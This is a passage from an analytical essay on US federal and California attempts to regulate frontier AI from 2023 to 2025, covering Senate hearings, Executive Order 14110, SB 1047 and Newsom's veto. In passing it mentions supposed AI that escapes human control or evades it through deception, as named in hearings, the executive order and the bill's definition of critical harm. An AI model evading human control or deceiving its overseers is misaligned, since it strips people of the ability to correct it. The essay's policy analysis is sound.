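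Support for an agency was broad, but the reasons for it varied. Lindsey Graham, the committee's senior Republican, compared AI with nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a licence. Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, said Congress could never keep up with the speed of technology. He had introduced a bill for a digital regulator the year before, so his support predated Altman's testimony. Several senators also said they regretted having done nothing about social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. That is a reason to act early on any new technology, whether or not it leads to AGI.

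### Blumenthal's change of mind

Blumenthal is the member of Congress most likely to have been persuaded by imminent-AGI arguments. In May, after talking privately with Altman, he said that the more dangerous systems might be closer than many people appreciated. He also warned that companies would "run circles around" a new agency unless Congress gave it money and scientists. By the hearing of 25 July he had "come to the conclusion that we need some kind of regulatory agency", and he wanted it to research countermeasures against AI that had escaped human control. In the July transcript, also published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he explains that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was "scary" and that the witnesses' written testimony had reinforced their fears.

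This change of position followed the argument and concerned the same point, but it had limits. Blumenthal's first question to the July witnesses was about the 2024 election, because, he said, there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress". His office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, also began with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Hawley's office, emphasised supply chains, offshored jobs and Big Tech's hold over smaller AI firms. If senators tailor their explanations to their audience, as Grose and colleagues found, neither man seems to have thought that voters wanted to hear first about loss of control.

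The two senators announced a framework for a law on 8 September 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists its five parts: licences issued by an independent oversight body, legal accountability for harm, national security, transparency, and protection for consumers and children. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) reported that companies would need a licence to work on face recognition or on models like GPT-4. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy (2023), but no full bill followed.

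Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed one part of their programme as a bill in June 2023. It would have denied generative AI the protection of Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. In December, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the roll call but that any single senator can stop. Ted Cruz, a Republican from Texas, objected, and the bill went no further.

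### Schumer's forums and the roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader until January 2025, had more control than any other senator over what reached the floor. He sounded receptive in June 2023 when, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, he cited experts who predicted that the world could be unrecognisable "in just a few years". He thought ordinary committee hearings were inadequate and promised Insight Forums, closed-door meetings between senators and invited experts. He held nine that autumn.

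The eighth forum, on 6 December, dealt with "doomsday scenarios". In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside one hour for long-term risks and another for solutions. One participant was Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, submitted beforehand, Bourgon (2023) argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI. During the discussion, he said that such systems would be different and that the playbook of the past fifty years would not be enough for them.

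Schumer had also invited people who disagreed. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote of "vastly overhyped fears of catastrophe" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Ng, 2023). Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (Omaar, 2023) that describing developers as playing God was misleading. Axios (2023) listed a trade-union technology director and a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among the other guests.

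A senator with no view would have heard experts on both sides. Schumer told reporters that the panellists had been calmer than the public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed points he thought everyone could accept, including that AI carried "both immediate and long-term risks" and that competition among open-source developers could help safety. Later that month, Fortune (2023) reported that he thought drafting a comprehensive bipartisan law would be "exceedingly ambitious".

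Schumer and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, published an AI roadmap on 15 May 2024. It was a report, so the Senate had nothing to vote on. They recommended spending at least $32 billion a year on non-military AI research and left the writing of laws to the committees. They also asked the committees to define AGI better, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and then work out a policy. Schumer had talked of enormous change within a few years and used this to argue for investment, as von der Leyen did in 2025.

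### Narrower bills

A month before the roadmap came out, four other senators sent a more limited plan to the senators writing it. Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King proposed rules only for the extreme risks of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. Developers of the largest models would have to notify the government before training and obtain a licence before release, and sellers of large quantities of AI chips would have to carry out know-your-customer checks. The argument for these rules is based on near-term capabilities and does not depend on AGI.

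With Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, the group turned the plan into the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which they introduced on 19 December 2024. Romney was retiring, and the bill expired without a vote when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

The Senate Commerce Committee approved a much weaker measure, the Future of AI Innovation Act, on 31 July 2024. The bill would have given a permanent legal basis to the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models with their developers' agreement. It never reached the floor, even though it placed no duty on developers.

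Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and Cruz became chairman of the Commerce Committee. That month Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. On 8 May he testified to Cruz's committee at a hearing about competition with China, and said that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. He had become more confident in his AGI forecast since 2023, but no longer supported the licensing he once thought it called for.

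AGI came up more directly in the House on 25 June, at a hearing of the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the imminent-AGI argument in full, telling members that he expected transformative AI by around the end of 2026. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said he was preparing an AGI safety bill, the response that advocates of the argument hoped for. But a select committee of this kind cannot send legislation to the floor.

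Hawley and Blumenthal tried again that autumn with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), dated 29 September. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers could not release a model without taking part. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the minimum fine for refusing as $1 million a day. One aim was to gather data on how likely incidents such as loss of control were, according to PYMNTS (2025), citing Axios. The premise of AGI is in the bill itself, whose opening clause refers to AI advancing towards human-level ability. The Senate referred the bill to Cruz's committee the day it was introduced, and in June 2026 Legisletter still listed that referral as the latest action.

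| Proposal | Date | How far it went |
|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | One senator blocked it on the floor; no roll call |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | Never became a full bill |
| Romney group's framework | April 2024; bill in December 2024 | No committee or floor vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | April 2024 | Approved in committee; no floor vote |
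| Schumer group's roadmap | May 2024 | A report, with nothing to vote on |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | September 2025 | Referred to committee; no vote |

Congress did legislate about AGI in one minor way. The annual defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 instructs the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee is to study how the armed forces should prepare, and the provision places no new duties on developers.

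### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 without needing a vote in Congress. Most of the order covered matters such as discrimination, privacy, workers and the government's own use of AI. For frontier models, he relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from companies for national defence. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about the training, the results of its safety tests and how it protected the model from theft.

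That is ten times the EU's threshold. A developer would pass it by training a trillion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. No publicly known model had reached it when Biden signed. Operators of computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second also had to report. Such a cluster would take under twelve days to reach 10^26 operations at its full theoretical speed. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

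The low figure for biology and the order's definition of the models it covered both suggest that the drafters were thinking about weapons. The definition lists help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyber attacks, and evasion of human control through deception. All but the last are arguments about near-term capabilities.

Biden's own motives are less certain. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen AI-made fake images of himself and his dog, had learned about voice cloning, and had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which the villain is a rogue AI. This is a good story that an aide told on the day of the signing, so it deserves only modest weight. At the ceremony Biden made the pace argument, saying that the next five or ten years would bring more technological change than the past fifty.

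Politico reported in December 2023 that staff at RAND, a research institute, had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rules. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. People who took those risks seriously were therefore involved in the drafting, but this does not show that they persuaded anyone that AGI was imminent, or that they needed to.

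The order lasted less than fifteen months. In July 2024 the Republican platform promised to repeal it as a burden on innovation. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed reporting rule in September but never completed it, and Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had needed only a president's support, so a change of president was enough to end it. Hawley and Blumenthal reused the order's figure of 10^26 in their 2025 bill.

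### The law that did pass

On 19 May 2025, four months after the revocation, Trump signed an AI law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Websites and apps must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Cruz wrote the bill with Klobuchar. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 February, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April.

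Supporters of the Take It Down Act could point to people who had already been harmed, which witnesses on AGI could not. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas used an app to turn an ordinary photograph of her into a nude image and shared it. She and her mother spent months trying to get the image removed from Snapchat, which took it down after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Berry told the story in Washington herself.

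Victims' stories only partly explain why TAKE IT DOWN passed. Bereaved parents also supported the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms reduce harm to children. It passed the Senate 91–3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it. TAKE IT DOWN had itself failed once, when the Senate passed an earlier version in December 2024 and House leaders put it into a large spending bill that collapsed after Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package. Berry's story was the same in both years, but by the spring of 2025 the First Lady, Melania Trump, was campaigning for the bill and the president had promised to sign it.

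### Why the frontier bills stalled

Committee jurisdiction explains much of why Congress passed no frontier AI law. Hawley and Blumenthal could hold hearings in Judiciary, but their 2025 bill went to Commerce, where neither had a seat. The Commerce chairman, Ted Cruz, had blocked their Section 230 bill and in 2025 was backing a moratorium on state AI laws. He was also the lead sponsor of TAKE IT DOWN. Cruz came closest to being a pivotal actor on the 2025 bill, and there is no sign that he accepted the AGI warnings or thought they called for federal licences.

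His influence cannot explain the earlier failures. In 2023 and 2024 Democrats ran the Senate and its committees, and Schumer, the majority leader, was holding forums on doomsday scenarios. He could have pressed for a vote on a licensing bill and chose not to. The Republican House might well have rejected the bill, which would have been a reason not to spend floor time on it. The change of administration is likewise a good explanation for the end of Biden's order but a poor one for the two years of inaction before it.

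Industry opposition grew over the period. In May 2023 OpenAI was asking for licences. "I can't recall when we've had people representing large corporations," Richard Durbin, the Judiciary chairman, told Altman, "plead with us to regulate them." IBM preferred rules for particular uses and told Graham that no new agency was necessary. Two years later Altman also opposed requiring approval before release. Meta, Snap and other large platforms, by contrast, endorsed TAKE IT DOWN. But Congress did not pass a licensing law even while OpenAI, the best-known AI company, was requesting one.

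The scope of a proposal also mattered. Hawley and Blumenthal's framework would have required a new agency with power over an entire industry, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act created one crime and gave an existing regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, a removal rule to enforce. Small proposals could also fail, as the AI Safety Institute bill did, but none of the proposals for compulsory licences or testing got a committee vote.

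Congress also failed to pass a general privacy law by the end of 2025, although members of both parties had wanted one for years. Supporters of that law rely on present harms, and it has nothing to do with AGI. At the May 2023 hearing, Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, admitted that Congress had "failed to deliver on data privacy" even though industry was asking for rules. Congress would therefore probably not have regulated frontier models in these years, whichever of the four arguments the witnesses had used.

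## California's SB 1047: passed by the legislature, vetoed by the governor

California was more likely than Congress to pass a frontier-AI law. Democrats held both chambers and the governorship, the state had written its own privacy and net-neutrality rules when the federal government would not, and several of the largest developers were headquartered there. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required those developers to take precautions against catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

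### How the bill began

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represents San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. During 2023 he went to "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers, founders, campaigners and amateur philosophers discussed the technology's future. The New York Times traced the idea for the bill to those evenings, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who supported the bill. Alexander also writes that a former girlfriend of his was asked to explain AI risk to a state senator and worked out what to say on the drive to his office. A few months later, she heard that Wiener had taken her words seriously and was thinking about how he could help.

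Wiener first raised the subject in September 2023 with SB 294, an intent bill, which announces planned legislation and leaves the details for later. He introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three organisations co-sponsored it, which in California means they helped shape the bill and campaigned for it. The first was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the one-sentence warning about extinction in May 2023. The second was Encode Justice, which teenagers had founded to give young people a voice on AI. The third was Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for academics and start-ups that could not afford to train large models. Alexander supposes that somebody made a deal to combine two wish lists.

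SB 1047 very probably would not have been written without warnings about AI catastrophe. Wiener had proposed no AI law before he heard them, and an organisation founded to reduce catastrophic risk helped him write the bill. California would have passed some AI laws anyway, because other legislators were working on AI that year, but those laws dealt with subjects such as deepfakes and election misinformation.

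It is less clear that the imminence of AGI persuaded Wiener. Nobody has published what he heard about timing, either in the salons or in his office, and a person can take the risk of extinction seriously without expecting AGI in five years. He was also easier to persuade than most senators would have been, because he had written California's net-neutrality law and many of the people building AI, or worrying about it, were his constituents.

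### What the bill required

SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's executive order, and cost more than $100 million in computing. The bill also applied to companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. No existing model met the main thresholds in August 2024, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

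As computing became cheaper, the bill would have exempted more models trained with over 10^26 operations, because training them would have cost less than $100 million. Suppose a chip performs 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour. Training with just over 10^26 operations then takes about 71 million chip-hours and costs about $143 million, so the bill applies. If the rent falls to $1 an hour, the same training costs about $71 million and the bill no longer applies. A developer could then use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations before reaching $100 million.

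According to the official digest of the final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, a developer would have had to build in a way to shut a covered model down completely and write a safety and security protocol before training it. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance, and report safety incidents. Companies renting out enough computing power to train such a model would have had to check what their customers meant to do with it. The bill would have legally protected employees who reported dangers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote on thezvi that most of this amounted to having a policy, telling the state what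 it was and following it.

The bill's definition of critical harm shows which dangers Wiener had in mind. It covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the act would be a crime for a person to commit. This last category comes closest to the fear of losing control, but a system could cause such harm without matching people at most intellectual work. The bill rested on the near-term capability argument and did not mention AGI.

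### What Wiener gave up

Wiener amended the bill ten times between March and August, based on the versions listed in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The main changes all reduced the burden on developers.

| Subject | Earlier text | Final text | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Compute threshold, with no minimum cost | Training must also cost more than $100 million | Start-ups and universities |
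| Shutdown | Reached copies in other people's hands | Only models the developer controls | Open-source developers |
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" | Large developers |
| False statements to the state | Perjury | No perjury penalty | Large developers |
| Lawsuits by the attorney general | Possible over negligent practices before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat, for damages | Anthropic, which had asked for this |
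| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Small Board of Frontier Models within an existing agency | Anthropic, and a state short of money |

Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* describes a version of the bill in which the Frontier Model Division would have reviewed developers' annual certifications and published summaries of its findings. Under that version, a developer would have been exempt from most duties if it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability in its model. Critics objected that nobody could rule that out for a model that did not exist yet.

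The most important concessions came in August, just before the floor votes. The San Francisco public broadcaster KQED reported that the amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and no longer created a new division. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) also reports that the amendments removed the perjury penalty and changed the legal standard. Wiener told KQED that he had made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom, since California had a huge budget deficit.

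Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Alexander counts the letter as support, which slightly overstates Anthropic's position. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules on national-security risks should come from the federal government.

People who feared catastrophe got the bill written, but the changes to it came from people who feared liability, cost or the end of open-source AI. It is hard to find a clause in the successive versions that was strengthened by a supporter's argument about short timelines.

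### The votes

In the early committee votes for which party figures are available, every Democrat backed the bill and the Republicans did not vote. One senator voted against it on the floor in May, but most of the opposition came in August.

| Date in 2024 | Body | For–against | How members divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 | 2 absent |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 | 5 absent |
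| 6 May | Senate Appropriations Committee, to hold the bill while it weighed the cost | 7–0 | All members in favour |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 | 5 Democrats for; 2 Republicans did not vote |
| 21 May | Senate floor | 32–1 | 7 absent |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 | 8 Democrats for; 3 Republicans did not vote |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 | 2 absent |
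| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 | 11 Democrats for; 3 Republicans against |
| 28 August | Assembly floor | 48–16 | 46 Democrats and 2 Republicans for; 7 Democrats and 9 Republicans against; 9 Democrats and 6 Republicans did not vote |
| 29 August | Senate floor | 30–9 | 1 Democrat and 8 Republicans against; 1 did not vote |

The vote totals up to July come from LegiScan's *Votes*, and the later ones come from FastDemocracy's copy of the official history. Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* gives the party figures for 16 May. The Senate had 32 Democrats and eight Republicans that month, so the 32–1 floor vote, with seven absences, fits the pattern in committee.

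Other published figures for the two August floor votes are slightly wrong. Senator Scott Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate vote the next day as 29–9. Alexander repeats both figures. The official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists 48 members for the bill and 16 against. One member switching from aye to no after the press release went out would account for the difference.

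LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* and Ghaffary (2024) of Bloomberg both reported an Assembly vote of 41–9. That was probably the count when the clerk closed the roll. California lets members add their votes later in the day if the outcome doesn't change. For example, according to CalMatters's transcript, the presiding member announced a 49–0 vote on a school transfer bill that same afternoon, but the Journal records 76–0.

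When the roll closed in the 80-seat Assembly, SB 1047 had exactly the 41 votes it needed to pass. Seven members on each side then added their votes. A member who joins after a bill has passed takes little risk, so the final count makes the bill's passage look safer than it was.

The seven Democratic no votes are also a stronger sign of opposition than they would be elsewhere, because California Democrats who dislike a bill usually skip the vote. Nine more skipped this one, so 16 of the 62 Democrats withheld their support from a bill by a prominent member of their own party.

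At least two Democrats, one in each chamber, turned against the bill. Jacqui Irwin voted for it in the Assembly's privacy committee in June and against it on the floor in August. Josh Becker, whose Senate district includes much of Silicon Valley, voted for it in committee in May and was the only Democrat in his chamber to vote against it in August. Both switched after Wiener had weakened the bill, so the summer's campaign by technology companies and members of Congress is a likelier cause than the severity of the text.

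### What supporters said on the floor

Floor debate was brief. CalMatters' recordings last 15 minutes for the Assembly, four for the Senate in May and two for the Senate's final vote. Steve Bennett, a Democrat, presented the bill in the Assembly. Devon Mathis, one of the two Republicans who voted for it, said it was time that Big Tech played by "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something", and that the last thing anyone needed was for the power grid or water systems to go out. His argument was about infrastructure and corporate power, and didn't depend on AGI being possible.

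Outside the chamber, too, people supported the bill for different reasons. In *Assembly Advances SB1047 Positioning California as the Leader in AI Safety* (2024), Economic Security California Action welcomed the vote as a defeat for companies that had put profits over the public interest. Elon Musk, whose AI company the bill would have covered, said he had favoured regulating AI for over twenty years, just as the state regulates any product that might endanger the public. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, worried that companies would copy its members' voices and take their work. According to Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Alexander quotes, some of the actors who signed a letter supporting the bill did not believe in catastrophic risk from AI.

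Scientists and safety groups made the more urgent claims. Anthropic warned that serious misuse could come in "as little as 1-3 years". In September more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies wrote to Newsom that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. Geoffrey Hinton pointed to the pace of progress, saying that nobody would have predicted how far AI would come when he trained early versions of today's algorithms forty years ago. Supporters rarely argued in public that AGI itself was imminent.

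The survey figures Wiener's office cited were also about risk, not how soon AGI would arrive: 70% of AI researchers wanted safety given more priority, and 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI in the hands of dangerous groups. The figures appear to come from a 2023 survey of nearly 2,800 researchers by AI Impacts, a forecasting project. In the same survey, researchers gave an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, which would not have supported an argument that AGI was close.

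### The veto message

The legislature sent SB 1047 to Newsom on 9 September, and he had until the end of the month to decide. He begins his veto letter by writing that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which he credits to the state's research, education, workers and intellectual freedom.

Newsom's central objection was that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. He argued that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The same law would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Wiener replied that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, but the two complaints are consistent, because a poor measure of danger will miss some dangerous models and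 catch some harmless uses. Aleph Alpha had made much the same objection to the EU's threshold a year earlier.

Newsom implies that regulation should depend on whether a system is deployed in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. France, Germany and Italy had wanted the same approach in 2023. It suits software that screens job applicants, but Alexander points out that it does not suit bioterrorism. If Meta publishes a model and a terrorist group adapts it to design a virus, a rule for whoever deploys the system would apply to the terrorists, who are unlikely to obey it.

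Senator Scott Wiener could also have addressed the worry about small models by copying the much lower threshold for biological models in Biden's executive order. His bill already told a state agency to update the definition of a covered model every year, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. This partly answers Newsom's complaint that a law must be able to adapt, though the agency could change only the compute figure and not the $100 million minimum. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener says he would have welcomed such criticism while there was still time to amend the bill. There was no campaign for stricter rules on small models, and opponents had spent the year demanding that the bill leave small models alone.

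The concessions in the letter are harder to explain as politeness to industry. Newsom rejects the view that "there's no problem here to solve" and OpenAI's argument to him that California should not deal with national-security risks. He says a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress does nothing. He wants safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors in place before a major catastrophe happens. Newsom had no need to write any of this if he thought the subject was science fiction, and writing it made it harder for him to refuse another frontier bill.

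Newsom would not accept a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of how AI's abilities are developing. This is the closest his veto letter comes to addressing when AGI might arrive. Newsom treats the speed of AI progress as something the state does not yet know and should find out before it legislates. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that he announced work on such an analysis the same day, with the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others. Their report mattered to his next decision on a frontier bill. For anyone who expected AGI within three years, a year of study would take a third of the remaining time.

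### Demonstrable and hypothetical risks

Senior members of Newsom's own party in Congress opposed SB 1047 before he vetoed it. Zoe Lofgren, whose district is in Silicon Valley, objected in August that the bill focused heavily on hypothetical existential risks while largely ignoring demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She and seven other California Democrats in the House then urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, published her own letter calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", as quoted by KQED.

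Newsom used the same contrast on 17 September at a conference held by the software company Salesforce. He asked which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and said, "I can't solve for everything." He also worried that the bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open-source AI. These remarks deserve more weight than a later explanation would because he made them twelve days before the veto, though he had a reason to sound sympathetic to an audience full of technology executives.

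The veto letter drops the word "hypothetical" but still refers to "demonstrable risks", "actual threats" and the "specific, known risks" covered by bills the governor had signed. It also calls SB 1047 well-intentioned, as Pelosi had, though politicians often say this about bills they oppose.

Lofgren's description of the bill was not very accurate. A cyberattack that does $500 million in damage, one of the harms the bill covered, is far less severe than human extinction, and cyberattacks on infrastructure were already happening. The label was plausible because of the bill's supporters. One co-sponsor had organised the extinction statement, and Bengio and Hinton, two of its best-known signatories, were the scientists Wiener's office quoted most. Opponents could therefore attack the supporters' beliefs about the future without addressing the duties in the bill.

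The contrast also let Democrats oppose this bill while still supporting AI regulation. Pelosi and Lofgren could say that Wiener had chosen the wrong risks without arguing that technology companies should be free of rules. Newsom did the same when he listed the AI bills he had signed that month.

### Donors and party politics

Alexander thinks the reasons in the letter were a pretext and that Newsom was repaying donors. He names the investor Ron Conway, a close Newsom ally who had given $200,000 to fight the 2021 recall campaign against the governor and had organised other technology leaders to oppose it. Conway "apparently lobbied against the bill", Alexander writes. He suspects something similar of two other wealthy opponents, Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, and refers readers to reporting by Politico.

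This is weak evidence for a specific bargain. Most of Alexander's account comes from anonymous people who had just lost the fight over the bill, and he admits he doesn't fully understand why Conway cared so much about it, since Conway had no more money in AI than many other investors. Nobody has published a record of what Conway said to the governor. The general point is sounder. Newsom had long-standing relationships with several of the bill's richest opponents, while the AI safety groups were new to Sacramento and had done nothing for him.

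The organised business lobby also opposed the bill. Eight groups, including NetChoice, TechFreedom and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, signed a letter to Newsom, according to Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*. CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have put California's position as the global centre of innovation "at tremendous risk".

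Investors did not behave as though they believed this. Alexander reports that a prediction market gave the bill a 33% chance of being signed the day before the veto. If signing it would have cut the value of AI companies by 3%, the veto should have raised their shares by about 1%. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose about 0.5% on average, the same as the Nasdaq. This test is rough, because ordinary daily trading can hide a 1% movement and these companies sell to the whole world, but it is evidence against the more extreme predictions. It reveals little about Newsom, who may have believed them or may have cared only that his donors did.

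Pelosi may have had a personal motive for opposing the bill. Wiener was expected to run for her seat when she retired, and Alexander repeats a rumour that she wanted it for her daughter. The rumour may be true, but her opposition can be explained without it, because she represented San Francisco and many of her constituents and supporters worked in technology or invested in it.

### The poll

Public opinion appeared to favor Wiener's bill. Opponents had published a poll that described it in hostile terms. According to Alexander, supporters then agreed on fairer wording with people on the other side, and Californians polled with that wording backed the bill by 62% to 25%. He reports strong support in both parties, among young and old, and among technology workers.

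The joint wording makes the result more credible than most campaign polls, although Alexander is a supporter and the only source for it here. Still, the result probably put little pressure on Newsom. Respondents had just read a description of a bill that most Californians would never have heard of, and few were likely to choose a governor because of it. Term limits also barred Newsom from running again in 2026. Conway and Pelosi, by contrast, knew exactly what the bill was and would remember his decision.

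### Why Newsom vetoed it

Few supporters made the imminent-AGI argument to Newsom in public, so the veto cannot quite be explained by his having heard it and found it unconvincing. Most told him that dangerous capabilities were near, or that AI was moving fast. He accepted much of that, at least on paper, including that the state must act before a catastrophe, but he said he lacked good enough evidence to write this particular law. If the supporters failed to persuade him, it was on the quality of the forecast and the choice of a size threshold.

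There is better evidence that talk of catastrophe gave opponents a line of attack. Lofgren contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones in her objections in August. Newsom drew the same contrast in his remarks in mid-September and, in softer words, in his veto letter. He may have arrived at it independently, since it was common in debates about AI by then. But it is the only argument that can be traced from a named opponent to Newsom before he decided. Wiener's opponents could not have used it against a bill on deepfakes.

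It is still unclear whether this line of attack changed the outcome. The same House Democrats also complained about open-source AI and the state's economy, and would have done so even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The companies, the chamber of commerce, Pelosi and old donors of Newsom's opposed the bill, while scientists, actors and Elon Musk supported it, and a poll showed public support. A governor with national ambitions could have made his decision based on who was on each side, without considering the bill's contents. This explanation is more likely because Newsom's behaviour fit poorly with his stated objections, above all his failure to ask for amendments that would have met them.

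Newsom did not always side with the industry, which counts against this last explanation. He signed over a dozen AI bills that September, and a year later he signed a narrower frontier bill by the same author. Neither fact refutes the explanation, because those bills were much less of a threat to the large developers. But they do suggest that he objected to the burden SB 1047 would place on people he cared about, rather than to any law on catastrophic risk. Politics probably decided the veto, and the criticism that the risks were hypothetical gave him a respectable way to explain it.

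The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill had passed with 30 votes in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly. Neither chamber tried, and the legislature had not overridden a governor in more than forty years. The nine Assembly Democrats who had not voted could have supplied the six missing votes, but members who would not back Wiener's bill when they risked nothing by doing so were unlikely to back it against their own governor.

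## The federal attempts to block state AI laws, 2025

California could still pass another frontier AI bill after Newsom's veto, and New York legislators were writing one. In 2025 Republican leaders in Washington tried to stop all such bills with a moratorium on state AI laws. They failed in July and again in December. Both times, the people most worried about AI were defending the states' power to regulate rather than asking for a new law. Most of the laws at risk dealt with deepfakes, fraud, children or consumer protection.

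### A moratorium inside a budget bill

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained President Trump's tax and spending plans. The moratorium took up about 450 words of a bill more than a thousand pages long. According to PolitiFact, it would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law or regulation that restricted AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said states could still pass criminal laws and "laws of general applicability". A state could therefore have prosecuted a fraudster who used a chatbot, but could not have enforced a rule written for chatbots. The House passed the bill by a single vote on 22 May, according to The Daily Beast.

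The moratorium was in a budget bill because of Senate procedure. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Reconciliation, a special procedure for budget bills, needs only a simple majority. However, the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget, and the Senate parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, judges which provisions break the rule. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, expected her to reject the moratorium. "Nobody has any belief that this is primarily a budgetary thing," he said in Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025).

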